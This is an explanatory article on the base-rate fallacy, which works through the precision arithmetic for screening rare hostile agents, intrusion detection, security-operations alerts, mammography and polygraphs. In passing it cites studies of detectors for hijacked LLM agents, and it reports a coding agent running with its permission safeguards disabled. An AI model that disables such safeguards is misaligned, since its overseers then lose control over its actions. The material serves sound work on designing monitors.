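# The base-rate fallacy in screening many benign agents for a few hostile ones

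## Why most alarms are false when hostile agents are rare

The base-rate fallacy is the error of judging a positive test result by the test's accuracy alone and ignoring the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the population being tested. Doctors face this problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, and security staff face it when they search ordinary traffic for a rare attack. So does any agent, human or software, in an open multi-agent setting, where agents of unknown origin can enter, leave and deal with one another. Most of its counterparts, the other agents it must decide whether to deal with, are benign. A few are hostile, meaning that they intend to harm those they deal with or that an attacker has hijacked them to do so.

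Suppose an agent meets 10,000 counterparts, 10 of them hostile. Its detector flags 99% of hostile counterparts and 1% of benign ones. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 hostile counterparts and about 100 of the 9,990 benign ones. Only about 9% of these roughly 110 alarms are true, even though the detector classifies 99% of each group correctly.

Four rates describe this example. The base rate, p, is the hostile share of the population before any test, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate, d, is the share of hostile cases that the detector flags, here 99%. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of benign cases that the detector flags, here 1%. Medical papers usually report its complement, specificity, which would be 99%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 9%. Medical writers call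 it positive predictive value, and Axelsson (2000) calls it the Bayesian detection rate in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the classic treatment of the problem for computer security.

The detection rate is measured only among hostile agents, and the false-alarm rate only among benign ones. Precision, the share of alarms triggered by hostile agents, also depends on the relative size of the two groups. Here the benign group is 999 times as large, so false alarms from a small fraction of it can easily outnumber correct alarms, even if nearly every hostile agent is detected.

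### Bayes' theorem and the highest tolerable false-alarm rate

The count works for any numbers. In a population of N counterparts, pN are hostile and (1 − p)N are benign. The detector raises pdN true alarms and (1 − p)fN false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms makes N cancel:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999), or 0.090. The formula is the version of Bayes' theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) recommends when the probability of the evidence is known both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

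A second version of the theorem is often quicker, and it shows better where each part of the answer comes from. It uses odds, the number of hostile cases for each benign one. Before the test the odds of hostility are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. Among the flagged counterparts they are 9.9 to 99.9, or about 1 to 10. The alarm has multiplied the odds by 99, and 99 is simply the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

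odds after an alarm = p / (1 − p) × d / f

The factor d/f, called the likelihood ratio, depends on the detector, while the odds it multiplies depend on the population. Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of university slides on clinical diagnosis, applies the same test in two clinics. The test detects 87.5% of cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, so its likelihood ratio is 8.75 in both clinics. In the clinic where 1% of patients have the disorder, a patient who tests positive has an 8% probability of having it. Where 25% have it, the probability is 74%. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a similar example for software that detects AI-written essays. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a precision of about 16% if one essay in a hundred is AI-written, and 95% if half are.

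The odds form also yields a limit on the false-alarm rate. At least half of the alarms are true exactly when the odds after an alarm are 1 or more, and rearranging that condition gives

f ≤ dp / (1 − p)

When p is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the limit is roughly the detection rate times the base rate. The false-alarm rate among benign agents must therefore be lower than the share of hostile agents in the population. In the example, the limit is 0.099%, or about one benign counterpart in 1,000, and the detector's false-alarm rate of 1% is about ten times that. An agent that wanted nine in ten alarms to be true would need a false-alarm rate one-ninth of the limit, or about one in 9,000.

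The table gives the precision of a detector that catches 99% of hostile agents, for several base rates and false-alarm rates.

| Base rate | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The values repeat along the diagonals. Each time hostile agents become ten times rarer, the detector needs a false-alarm rate ten times lower to keep the same precision. *One or two serological assay testing strategy*, a modelling study of hepatitis tests, shows the same pattern. For a test with 99% specificity, true and false positives are equal in number when 1% of the population carries the infection, and false positives outnumber true ones more than tenfold when less than 0.1% does. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows the pattern for a hypothetical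 defence that stops 90% of attacks. If the defence wrongly stops 1% of benign interactions, its precision is 47.6% at a base rate of 1%. To reach about the same precision at a base rate of 0.1%, it can wrongly stop only 0.1% of benign interactions.

A precision figure from a test set does not carry over to a population with a different base rate. In one evaluation of a detector for failing AI agents, 87% of the recorded runs were failures, and precision was about 0.97 to 0.99. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recalculates precision for more realistic failure rates. With a detection rate of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, precision is 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% do. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which examines language models as judges of hidden intentions in other models' output, also calls high precision an artefact of high prevalence.

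### Why a better detection rate helps so little

When hostile agents are rare, reducing false alarms can improve precision much more than catching more hostile agents. In the example, the detection rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 1%, which gives 7 true alarms, 100 false ones, and a precision of 6.5%. Raising the detection rate to 100% increases the true alarms to 10, but precision only rises to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead, with the detection rate still at 70%, reduces the false alarms to 10 and raises precision to 41%.

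When hostile agents are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate can improve precision far more than raising the detection rate, because the false-alarm rate has more room to improve. A detection rate of 70% can rise by a factor of at most 1.43, because it cannot exceed 100%. The false-alarm rate has no such limit and could fall by a factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand if someone can build a good enough detector. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for intrusion detection, where even large differences in the detection rate barely changed precision.

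*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a comparison of detectors for AI-generated images, calculates that at a base rate of 1%, a single detector has a precision of 0.57, while an ensemble, which pools the outputs of several detectors, has a precision of 0.13. The ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. Together with the precision figures, this implies that the ensemble also caught about 6% more of the synthetic images, but that gain was too small to offset the extra false alarms. Small drops in specificity can also reduce precision sharply. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a test with 99% sensitivity for a condition with a base rate of 2%. Lowering the test's specificity from 99% to 96% halves its precision, from 66% to 33%.

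The detection rate has little effect on how likely an alarm is to be true, but it still matters because it determines how many hostile agents get through. An agent with a 70% detector will unknowingly deal with 3 of the 10 hostile agents.

All these calculations make the idealised assumption that d and f stay fixed while the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes but concedes that both can shift with the population. Human examiners are a known exception to this stability. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare. Researchers slipped extra cancer cases into a radiology practice's normal workload, where even with the additions only about 1% of cases were cancers, and compared the readings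 with those from a laboratory session in which cancers were common. The false-alarm rate also depends on which benign cases the detector meets. A population full of hard negatives, benign cases that resemble hostile ones, will produce more false alarms than a population of plainly harmless ones. The formula still holds when the rates shift, but it needs the rates for the population being screened, not those from the laboratory.

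### Why accuracy and AUROC hide the problem

Developers often summarise a detector in one number, and the most familiar is accuracy, the share of all cases that it classifies correctly. The detector in the example has an accuracy of 99%, because it is wrong about some 100 counterparts. A rule that calls every counterpart benign has an accuracy of 99.9%, because it is wrong only about the 10 hostile ones. Judged by accuracy alone, the agent would do better to replace the detector with this rule, even though the rule never detects a hostile counterpart.

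Psychologists worked this out in the 1950s. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, discussed the tests clinicians used to classify patients. They called a test efficient only if it produced more correct decisions than using the base rates alone. They added that reports on such tests almost never gave the base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test met this standard.

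Their standard is the same as the limit derived above. The detector makes p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f errors per case, and calling everyone benign makes p. The detector makes fewer errors exactly when (1 − p)f is smaller than pd, that is, when more than half of its alarms are true. Vrieze's figures for a scale from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, fit this. Where 45% of people had the condition in question, the scale had a precision of 0.72 and classified 82% of people correctly, against 55% for assuming that no one had the condition. At a base rate of 16% and with the same cutoff, precision was 0.38, and the scale classified 74% correctly, against 84% for assuming that no one had it. With a stricter cutoff, precision was 0.50, and both methods classified 84% correctly.

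Precision can also fall while accuracy stays the same. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) describe a classifier that correctly classifies 60% of positive cases and 60% of negative ones. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, its accuracy and precision are both 0.6. With 5 positives and 15 negatives, its accuracy is still 0.6, but its precision is 0.33.

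Researchers who know about this problem with accuracy often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most detectors give each case a score, and their operator picks a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hostile case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is a fair measure of how well a detector ranks cases, but it doesn't depend on the base rate, because it compares one hostile case with one benign case however many benign cases there are.

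AUROC also barely reflects how a detector performs at the low false-alarm rates needed when hostile agents are rare. The horizontal axis of the ROC curve covers false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. At a base rate of 0.1%, more than half of the alarms can be true only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%. That region is the leftmost thousandth of the axis, so it can contribute at most 0.001 to the area under the curve. A detector could catch no hostile agents in that region, catch every one just to the right of it, and still have an AUROC of 0.999.

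The detector with the higher AUROC is not always the better choice. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two illustrative scores that warn hospital staff when a patient's condition is about to worsen. The first has an AUROC of 0.93. At a detection rate of 85%, its precision is about 11%, and staff would answer 16 calls a day for every 100 patients. The second has an AUROC of 0.88, but at a detection rate of 70% its precision is 30%, with 6 calls a day. Some hospitals might still prefer the first for the extra cases it finds, but they could not see this trade-off from the AUROC figures alone. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a precision of 7.6% at a 2% attack rate.

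### The fact and the fallacy

When hostile agents are rare, most alarms are false as a matter of arithmetic. Even a perfect reasoner with the same detector would get the same 100 false alarms. The fallacy is to misjudge what one of those alarms means. An agent commits it when it sees its 99% detector fire and concludes that the counterpart is hostile with a probability of 99%, when the correct probability is 9%.

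The mistake is tempting because two different statements sound alike. If a detector raises an alarm for 1% of benign counterparts, people may conclude that only 1% of alarms come from benign counterparts. That conclusion is false and does not follow from the detector's false-alarm rate. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), a paper on statistical evidence against medical staff, illustrates the mistake with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test finds 90% of cases and gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people. In a million people, it produces 900 true positives and 9,990 false ones, so a patient with a positive result has about 1 chance in 12 of being ill, not the 99 in 100 that the false-positive rate might suggest.

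Bar-Hillel (1980), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, defines the fallacy as people's tendency to ignore base rates in favour of information about the individual case, when they should combine the two. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen had already noticed this among their colleagues, who tended to treat the sensitivity of a sign as if it were its predictive accuracy. Many experiments have since found such neglect. The probability that a flagged case is a true positive depends on prevalence by Bayes' theorem, and the fallacy is to overlook that dependence. Technical papers often use the term more loosely. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), for example, cites Bar-Hillel for the statement "That posterior probability depends on prevalence is the base-rate fallacy". The other common name, base-rate neglect,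 is clearer here because it can only refer to the error.

The two problems need different remedies. Teaching an agent Bayes' theorem may cure its base-rate neglect, but the agent will still have 110 alarms and won't know which 10 are true. A detector with fewer false alarms shortens that list but won't correct an agent that takes every remaining alarm at face value. An agent can also commit the fallacy and still get the right answer. If half of all counterparts were hostile, the detector's precision would be 99%, the same figure an agent would reach by ignoring the base rate. Someone who learned to trust a detector on a test set with equal numbers of hostile and benign cases has therefore had no occasion to notice the error.

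### What an alarm and a silence are worth

Ignoring alarms would be a mistake, even though 91% of them are false. An alarm raises the probability that a counterpart is hostile from 0.1% to 9%, a roughly ninetyfold increase. An agent that closely examines only the 110 flagged counterparts, rather than all 10,000, does about one ninetieth of the work and misses an average of 0.1 hostile counterparts.

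The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* distinguishes incremental evidence, which is how much a result raises a probability, from total evidence, which is how high the probability ends up. In its example, Joe is a random member of a population in which 3% use heroin, and he tests positive on a test with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The probability that he uses heroin rises from 3% to 22.7%. The result is strong incremental evidence because it raises the probability more than sevenfold, but the total evidence is still weak, and Joe is probably not a user. On this account, base-rate neglect is mistaking strong incremental evidence for strong total evidence. Dismissing every alarm because most are false also confuses the two, by treating weak total evidence as weak incremental evidence.

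Whether to act on an alarm that is probably false depends on how much harm each error would do. After an alarm in the example, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the counterpart is benign. Refusing to deal with it is therefore better if dealing with a hostile counterpart would do more than about ten times as much harm as turning a benign one away. An agent about to hand over payment details should probably refuse if it has other suppliers to choose from. An agent that only wants to read a public price list probably doesn't need to. Vrieze illustrates this with invented losses for a psychiatric patient who has a 1% risk of suicide. If needless hospitalisation is a loss of 100 units and a failure to hospitalise is a loss of 225, the expected loss is 99 units for admitting the patient and 2.25 for not doing so. If the two losses are instead 1 and 1,000, and the risk is still 1%, the expected losses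 become 0.99 and 10, so admission is the better choice.

Hospitals also accept low precision when a check takes little effort and may prevent severe harm. Romero-Brufau and colleagues consider a precision below 50% generally unacceptable in an ordinary diagnostic test, because the test would mislabel more than half of the people with a positive result. For an early warning score, a precision of 50% only means that staff look briefly at two patients for each one in danger.

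In the example, about 9,890 counterparts pass without an alarm, and on average 0.1 of them is hostile, so a counterpart that passes is benign with a probability of 99.999%. Most of that near-certainty comes from the population, because 99.9% of counterparts were benign before anyone tested them. If a poor detector caught only half of the hostile agents, the probability would still be 99.95%, and if a broken one never fired, it would be 99.9%. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. The absence of an alarm is still informative, since it divides the odds of hostility by 99 with the good detector and by about 2 with the poor one. But an operator who sees that 99.95% of the counterparts that passed were benign cannot conclude that the detector works, because the poor detector gives the same figure while missing 5 of the 10 hostile agents.

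## The intrusion-detection argument

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or network for signs of a break-in and alerts someone when it finds them. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limit such a system more than missed attacks do. The 2000 journal version kept the arithmetic and added some evidence about human operators and a comparison with published detectors.

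Axelsson's argument starts from a hypothetical installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its machines write about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and, from an earlier study of the traces that attacks leave in system logs, estimated that each affects ten records on average. That makes 20 hostile records in 1,000,000, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. He then treated each block of ten records as one event, so the detector judges 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile.

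With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector raises about one false alarm a day. If it catches both intrusions, two of its three alarms are true, a precision Axelsson gives as 66%. If it catches 70% of intrusions, it raises 1.4 true alarms for each false one, and precision falls to 58%. The table extends his calculation to higher false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision if d = 100% | Precision if d = 70% |
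|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms from 100,000 benign events, or fifty for every intrusion. Axelsson therefore wanted designers to compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expected to detect, not with the number of benign events. He also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more logs and he doubted that intrusions would increase at the same rate.

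### How many false alarms an operator tolerates

The arithmetic gives a detector's precision, but judging that precision too low also requires an assumption about the staff who respond to alarms. Axelsson assumed a single security officer who has other duties and can respond to only a few alarms, especially if about half are false. He called this a false-alarm rate of 50%, but the figure is the share of alarms that are false, not the share of benign events that trigger alarms.

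In 1999 Axelsson offered only his own belief that low precision would teach the security officer to ignore alarms. For the journal version he looked for experiments on this in intrusion detection and found none, so he turned to research on process automation and plant control, which covers the operators of nuclear power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. He took it to suggest that allowing 50% of alarms to be false was generous, since most operators would have lost faith in the device at that rate. He reported no figures from these studies and asked for more research.

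The required false-alarm rate depends heavily on this assumption. If an officer will investigate fifty false alarms to find one intrusion, the detector can have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the rate Axelsson required. Security officers may not behave like plant operators, because the two jobs allow different amounts of time to check an alarm before acting on it.

### The comparison with published detectors

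Axelsson set a target of 70% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and compared it with results from three studies. Where a study gave a range, he used the most favorable value. The detectors were of two broad types. Signature detection looks for patterns its designers specified in advance, such as those of known attacks, while anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a user or machine.

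In the largest study, Lincoln Laboratory evaluated signature-based systems on simulated traffic for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The best system came close to the target, but two others had at least ten times its false-alarm rate. In the second study, Warrender and colleagues tested several methods on system calls (the requests that programs make to an operating system), most of them recorded on working machines. Two methods also came close to the target. The third study, by Helman and Liepins, covered two anomaly detectors, both with false-alarm rates at least ten times too high.

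Several detectors missed the required false-alarm rate by one to three orders of magnitude, and some of those also detected less than 70% of intrusions. Axelsson estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be true. He concluded that anomaly detection might still be far from the target, while some signature-based systems could operate near it. In the first version of his paper, he had been more pessimistic, doubting that even detectors with predefined rules could reach the target. His division by type isn't entirely clear-cut, because Warrender and colleagues had trained their methods on normal activity to recognise departures from it, which is close to Axelsson's own description of anomaly detection.

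Axelsson also had doubts about the good result in the DARPA evaluation. US export restrictions kept him from examining the data. When the evaluators introduced new kinds of attacks, detection rates fell sharply but false alarms did not increase. He suspected this was because the evaluators had varied the attacks but not the background traffic. If so, the test showed little about how the systems would handle unfamiliar benign activity.

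### Which objections change the conclusion

Axelsson raised most of the obvious objections himself. He called his base rate subjective, admitted that he had "somewhat skirted" the question of what counts as one event, and noted that he had treated all intrusions as one kind. He added that proving that detectors could not meet his standard would take as much work as showing that they could.

A different base rate changes the false-alarm rate the detector needs, but not the argument. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, the detector could have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and keep the same precision. In practice, intrusions may well be rarer than two a day. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security operations centre, the team that monitors and responds to alerts, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications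 in Illinois. The site has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users, but its staff documented 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, fewer than three a year.

Axelsson counted attempts, however, and counting only successful attacks can change how accurate a detector appears. Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022. Only 0.01% belonged to successful attacks, while 27% belonged to attempts that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning that a rule had correctly matched an event with a legitimate explanation, and the researchers could not confidently explain the remaining 24%. An operator who wants to know about every attempt would therefore call at least 27% of these alerts true, while one who cares only about successful break-ins would call about one in 13,000 true.

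With two intrusions a day, at least half of the alarms can be true only if there are no more than two false ones a day, whatever event the designer chooses as the unit for the false-alarm rate. The choice does change the precision that a given rate produces. If the rate of 1 in 100,000 applied to single audit records instead of blocks of ten, the detector would raise ten false alarms a day, and if the officer saw each intrusion as one alarm, precision would be 17% instead of 66%. A rate per network packet or per login session would give other figures.

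The choice of unit weakens the comparison with published detectors, because those detectors classified events of different sizes. Axelsson rescaled the DARPA figures from 66,000 events a day to 100,000 and conceded that the DARPA events were perhaps larger than his. Gu, Fogla and colleagues had the same problem in *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability* when they tested the anomaly detector PHAD. They counted each packet of an attack separately and recorded a higher miss rate than PHAD's developers, who had counted whole attacks. Researchers can convert packets into connections by calling a connection malicious if any of its packets is, but no such conversion exists between packets and system calls. Axelsson's gaps of one to three orders of magnitude are therefore rough estimates.

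Alarms also arrive in clusters, which affects how much work they cause. In November 2021 an attacker entered a database server at the supercomputing centre through an account that had no password. The monitoring tool raised no alert during the break-in. It raised 1,101 over the next three and a half hours, and 1,069 of those concerned the same kind of login attempt. Yang and colleagues linked 1,114 alerts to successful attacks over the 19-month period, so this incident apparently accounts for nearly all of them.

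False alarms cluster too. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres. One described a customer that sold furniture with a name matching "drop table", a database command that deletes data. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the centre could not switch off the rule because it also caught real attacks. An analyst who knows the cause can dismiss each of these alarms in seconds, whereas a hundred unrelated alarms might take all day.

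Grouping alerts can therefore change Axelsson's practical conclusion, even if the underlying detectors don't change. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined alerts from different tools at a company with more than 50,000 employees. Their model detected all 592 attacks in the evaluation with 2 false positives, a precision of 99.7%. This result is far better than anything in Axelsson's comparison, but a model that works on alerts cannot find an attack that never caused one. At the supercomputing centre, 4 of the 11 successful attacks left no network alert.

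The conclusion can also change for some kinds of intrusion. A precise signature for a known exploit may almost never match benign activity, so its alarms can be mostly true even when the exploit is rare. An intruder who uses a stolen password is much harder to distinguish from the account's owner. However, using a separate detector for each kind of intrusion does not relax the overall limit. If the two daily intrusions were spread evenly over twenty kinds, the base rate for each kind would be 1 in 1,000,000, and each detector would need a false-alarm rate no higher than that for half of its alarms to be true.

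### Measures that include the base rate

Later researchers used the argument to explain why few systems reached practice and to propose better ways of scoring them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of research. Citing Axelsson, they wrote that even a very small false-alarm rate can make a detector unusable. They noted that a shop loses little when its software recommends the wrong book, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. They also argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding new kinds of attack.

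Gu and colleagues proposed a single score that takes the base rate into account. Let X record whether an event is an intrusion and Y whether the detector raises an alarm. Their score, called intrusion detection capability, is

C = I(X;Y) / H(X)

H(X), the entropy of X, measures the uncertainty about whether an event is an intrusion before the detector's output is known. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty the output removes. A perfect detector scores 1, and one whose alarms are unrelated to intrusions scores 0. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector with a 10% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.14. Cutting the miss rate to 1% raises the score to 0.18, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% raises it to 0.31. Like precision, the score rises more from reducing false alarms than from reducing misses.

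The capability score does not always favour the detector with the higher precision. Gu and colleagues compared two hypothetical detectors at the same base rate. One misses 1% of intrusions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and the other misses 30% and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The first has lower precision (0.49% against 0.70%) but a higher capability score (0.49 against 0.34). They considered this an advantage of the score, because precision barely reflects how many more attacks the first detector catches.

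Gu and colleagues' experiment on web attacks shows the disadvantage more clearly. PAYL, an anomaly detector, caught 10.6% of attack packets with a false-alarm rate of 0.07%. Snort, a signature-based system, caught only 1.2%, partly because the attack tool tried to evade it, but its false-alarm rate was about a thousand times lower. PAYL scored 0.033 and Snort 0.008, so Gu and colleagues judged PAYL better. At their base rate, about 15% of Snort's alarms would be true, against 0.15% of PAYL's. An operator with little time would probably prefer Snort, even though it misses almost all attack packets. Gu and colleagues suggested weighting misses and false alarms differently in such cases, but this brings back the subjective judgments they had hoped to avoid about how serious each kind of error is.

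*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cardenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) proposed a curve that keeps the detection rate and precision separate, plotting one against the other for a given base rate. The operator can see both and decide how to trade missed attacks against false alarms.

### Alerts in security operations centres

Alahmadi and colleagues took their title from an analyst who said that 99% of the alarms at one centre were false positives. That figure is the analyst's estimate, not a measured error rate, and the researchers found that most such alarms were benign triggers. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java is correct to raise an alarm when it finds one, but many companies keep old versions for business reasons. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and 2 disagreed.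 The few who gave figures for their own work differed widely. One found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

Benign triggers take up an analyst's time just as other false alarms do, but more accurate matching will not reduce them, because the rule has already matched what its author specified. The detector needs more information about the organisation, such as which old software it has decided to keep. Some rules are also too broad. According to *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), some research finds that companies' main problem is failing to cover new threats, while other studies attribute much of the unnecessary work to unspecific rules. The paper also repeats the criticism that using machine learning to sort the resulting alerts is an "end of pipe" solution.

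Security teams keep working at precisions far below what Axelsson thought an operator would tolerate. At the supercomputing centre, automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts in the later period. That left a team of nine with about 13,800 a day, or some 1,500 each, which is too many to investigate individually. Even so, in the attack reports that recorded the times, staff discovered about two-thirds of successful attacks on the day they began, though not necessarily through these alerts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that companies face 3,000 or more alerts a day and that many leave nearly half of them uninvestigated. He cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of teams could not keep pace.

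Companies' own AI agents now add to these alerts. Intezer's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) covers about 16.9 million alerts, of which some 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. The version that The Hacker News (2026) published in September classifies 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine security risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. A typical risk was a coding agent running with its permission safeguards disabled. Intezer classified its own data, and it sells software for investigating alerts, so it has a commercial interest in showing that most are noise.

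The 94.1% is also a share of alerts, not a false-alarm rate, which would require the number of harmless agent actions that raised no alert. Intezer does not give that number. Many of the false alarms came from coding agents that opened command shells, read stored credentials and created network tunnels as part of legitimate work. These actions are hard negatives because intruders do the same things early in an attack. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Unless real attacks increase as quickly, the share of alerts that are true alarms will fall.

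## Medical screening and the search for spies and terrorists

Doctors have long run screening programmes in which the share of alarms that are true is far below the 50% that Axelsson thought a security officer would tolerate. Governments that screen for spies and terrorists face the same base-rate problem, but their screening has achieved much less, partly because their alarms are harder to check. A doctor can usually find out within weeks whether a patient has the disease, while an investigator may never find out whether an employee is a spy.

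### Screening mammography

In screening mammography, a radiologist examines breast X-rays of women who have no symptoms and recalls those with suspicious images. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) cites US figures showing that radiologists recall 12% of women and that 4.4% of those recalls lead to a cancer diagnosis. Out of 1,000 women screened, radiologists therefore recall 120, of whom about 5 are diagnosed with cancer and about 115 are false alarms. For half of the recalls to lead to a cancer diagnosis, radiologists could recall only about 5 healthy women in 1,000.

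Other programmes recall fewer women. Sever, Pietrosanu and colleagues (2014), in *Breast screening mammograms*, report five years of results from Britain's National Health Service programme. *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance* covers 6.8 million screenings by 12 reading units between 2010 and 2019. The table uses that study's first-time screenings from 2010, and the precision figures in the last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

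| Programme | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12% | 5.3 | 4.4% |
| National Health Service, 2008–2013 | 4.8% | 8.3 | 17.5% |
| Twelve reading units, first screenings, 2010 | 5.0% | 7.0 | 14.0% |

The US programme recalls more than twice as many women and finds fewer cancers per 1,000. The programmes screen women of different ages and at different intervals, and a woman who had a clear mammogram last year has had little time to develop a new cancer, so the difference doesn't prove that American radiologists are worse at reading the images. But *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* cites earlier comparisons in which high recall rates did not significantly increase the number of cancers found. Recall rates for a first mammogram ranged from 1.4% in the Netherlands to 15% in the United States. So at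 least some of the extra false alarms seem to achieve very little.

Women attend screening repeatedly, so their risk of having at least one false alarm over the years is much higher than the rate for one visit. Ho and colleagues analysed nearly 3 million screenings of about 900,000 US women. They estimated that 56% of women who have a standard digital mammogram every year will get at least one false-positive recall in ten years. With tomosynthesis, a newer three-dimensional technique, the figure is 50%. Both estimates exclude a woman's first mammogram, which is more likely than later ones to produce a false alarm.

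Screening every two years instead of every year reduced the ten-year risk of a false positive to 38% with digital mammography and 36% with tomosynthesis. Lengthening the interval reduced the risk more than switching to tomosynthesis did. Ho and colleagues note that earlier research found similar benefits from both intervals for most women, although some women at high risk may do better with annual screening.

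### What follows a recall

A screening programme can work at a precision of a few percent because a recall leads to more tests, the last of which is a biopsy that checks tissue for cancer cells and determines whether the woman has cancer. In the study by Ho and colleagues, about 64% of false-positive recalls ended after further imaging, 23% ended with advice to return for a scan in six months, and 13% led to a recommendation for a biopsy. Out of 1,000 screenings, 88 led to a false recall, but only 12 led to a biopsy recommendation for a woman without cancer.

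If those 1,000 screenings also found about 5 cancers, as in the US figures above, then about three in ten women recommended for biopsy had cancer, compared with one in 23 of those recalled. Biopsy, which is harmful and expensive, is therefore reserved for a group in which cancer is fairly common. Most of the other recalled women get an answer from more images.

False positives still harm patients. Women who receive them may suffer anxiety and distress, at least for a time, and may lose wages or have to pay for part of the extra testing. A biopsy can cause pain, infection and scarring. Ho and colleagues also count the six-month follow-up as a harm, because the woman must wait that long for a final result. Over ten years of annual screening, about one woman in nine will get a biopsy recommendation that turns out to be a false alarm.

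For this reason, screening programmes limit how many people they recall for further tests. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* found that all 11 breast screening guidelines it reviewed used the recall rate as a measure of quality. Observational studies support an upper limit on that rate, above which additional recalls do more harm than good.

Doctors can also raise precision by choosing whom to test, as HIV testing shows. Suppose a test detects 99.8% of infections and gives a false positive for 0.2% of uninfected people. In a low-risk group of 100,000 people, 10 of them infected, it produces about 10 true positives and 200 false ones, a precision of 5%. In a high-risk group of the same size, 5,000 of them infected, it produces 4,990 true positives and 190 false ones, a precision of 96%. Laboratories follow a positive screening result with a different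 test before a doctor gives a diagnosis, and someone from the low-risk group has particular reason to wait for the second result.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. US agencies have used it to look for spies among their own staff. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of scientists calculated how well such screening could work on 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The committee assumed an AUROC of 0.90, which it considered higher than polygraphs achieve in the field.

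| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
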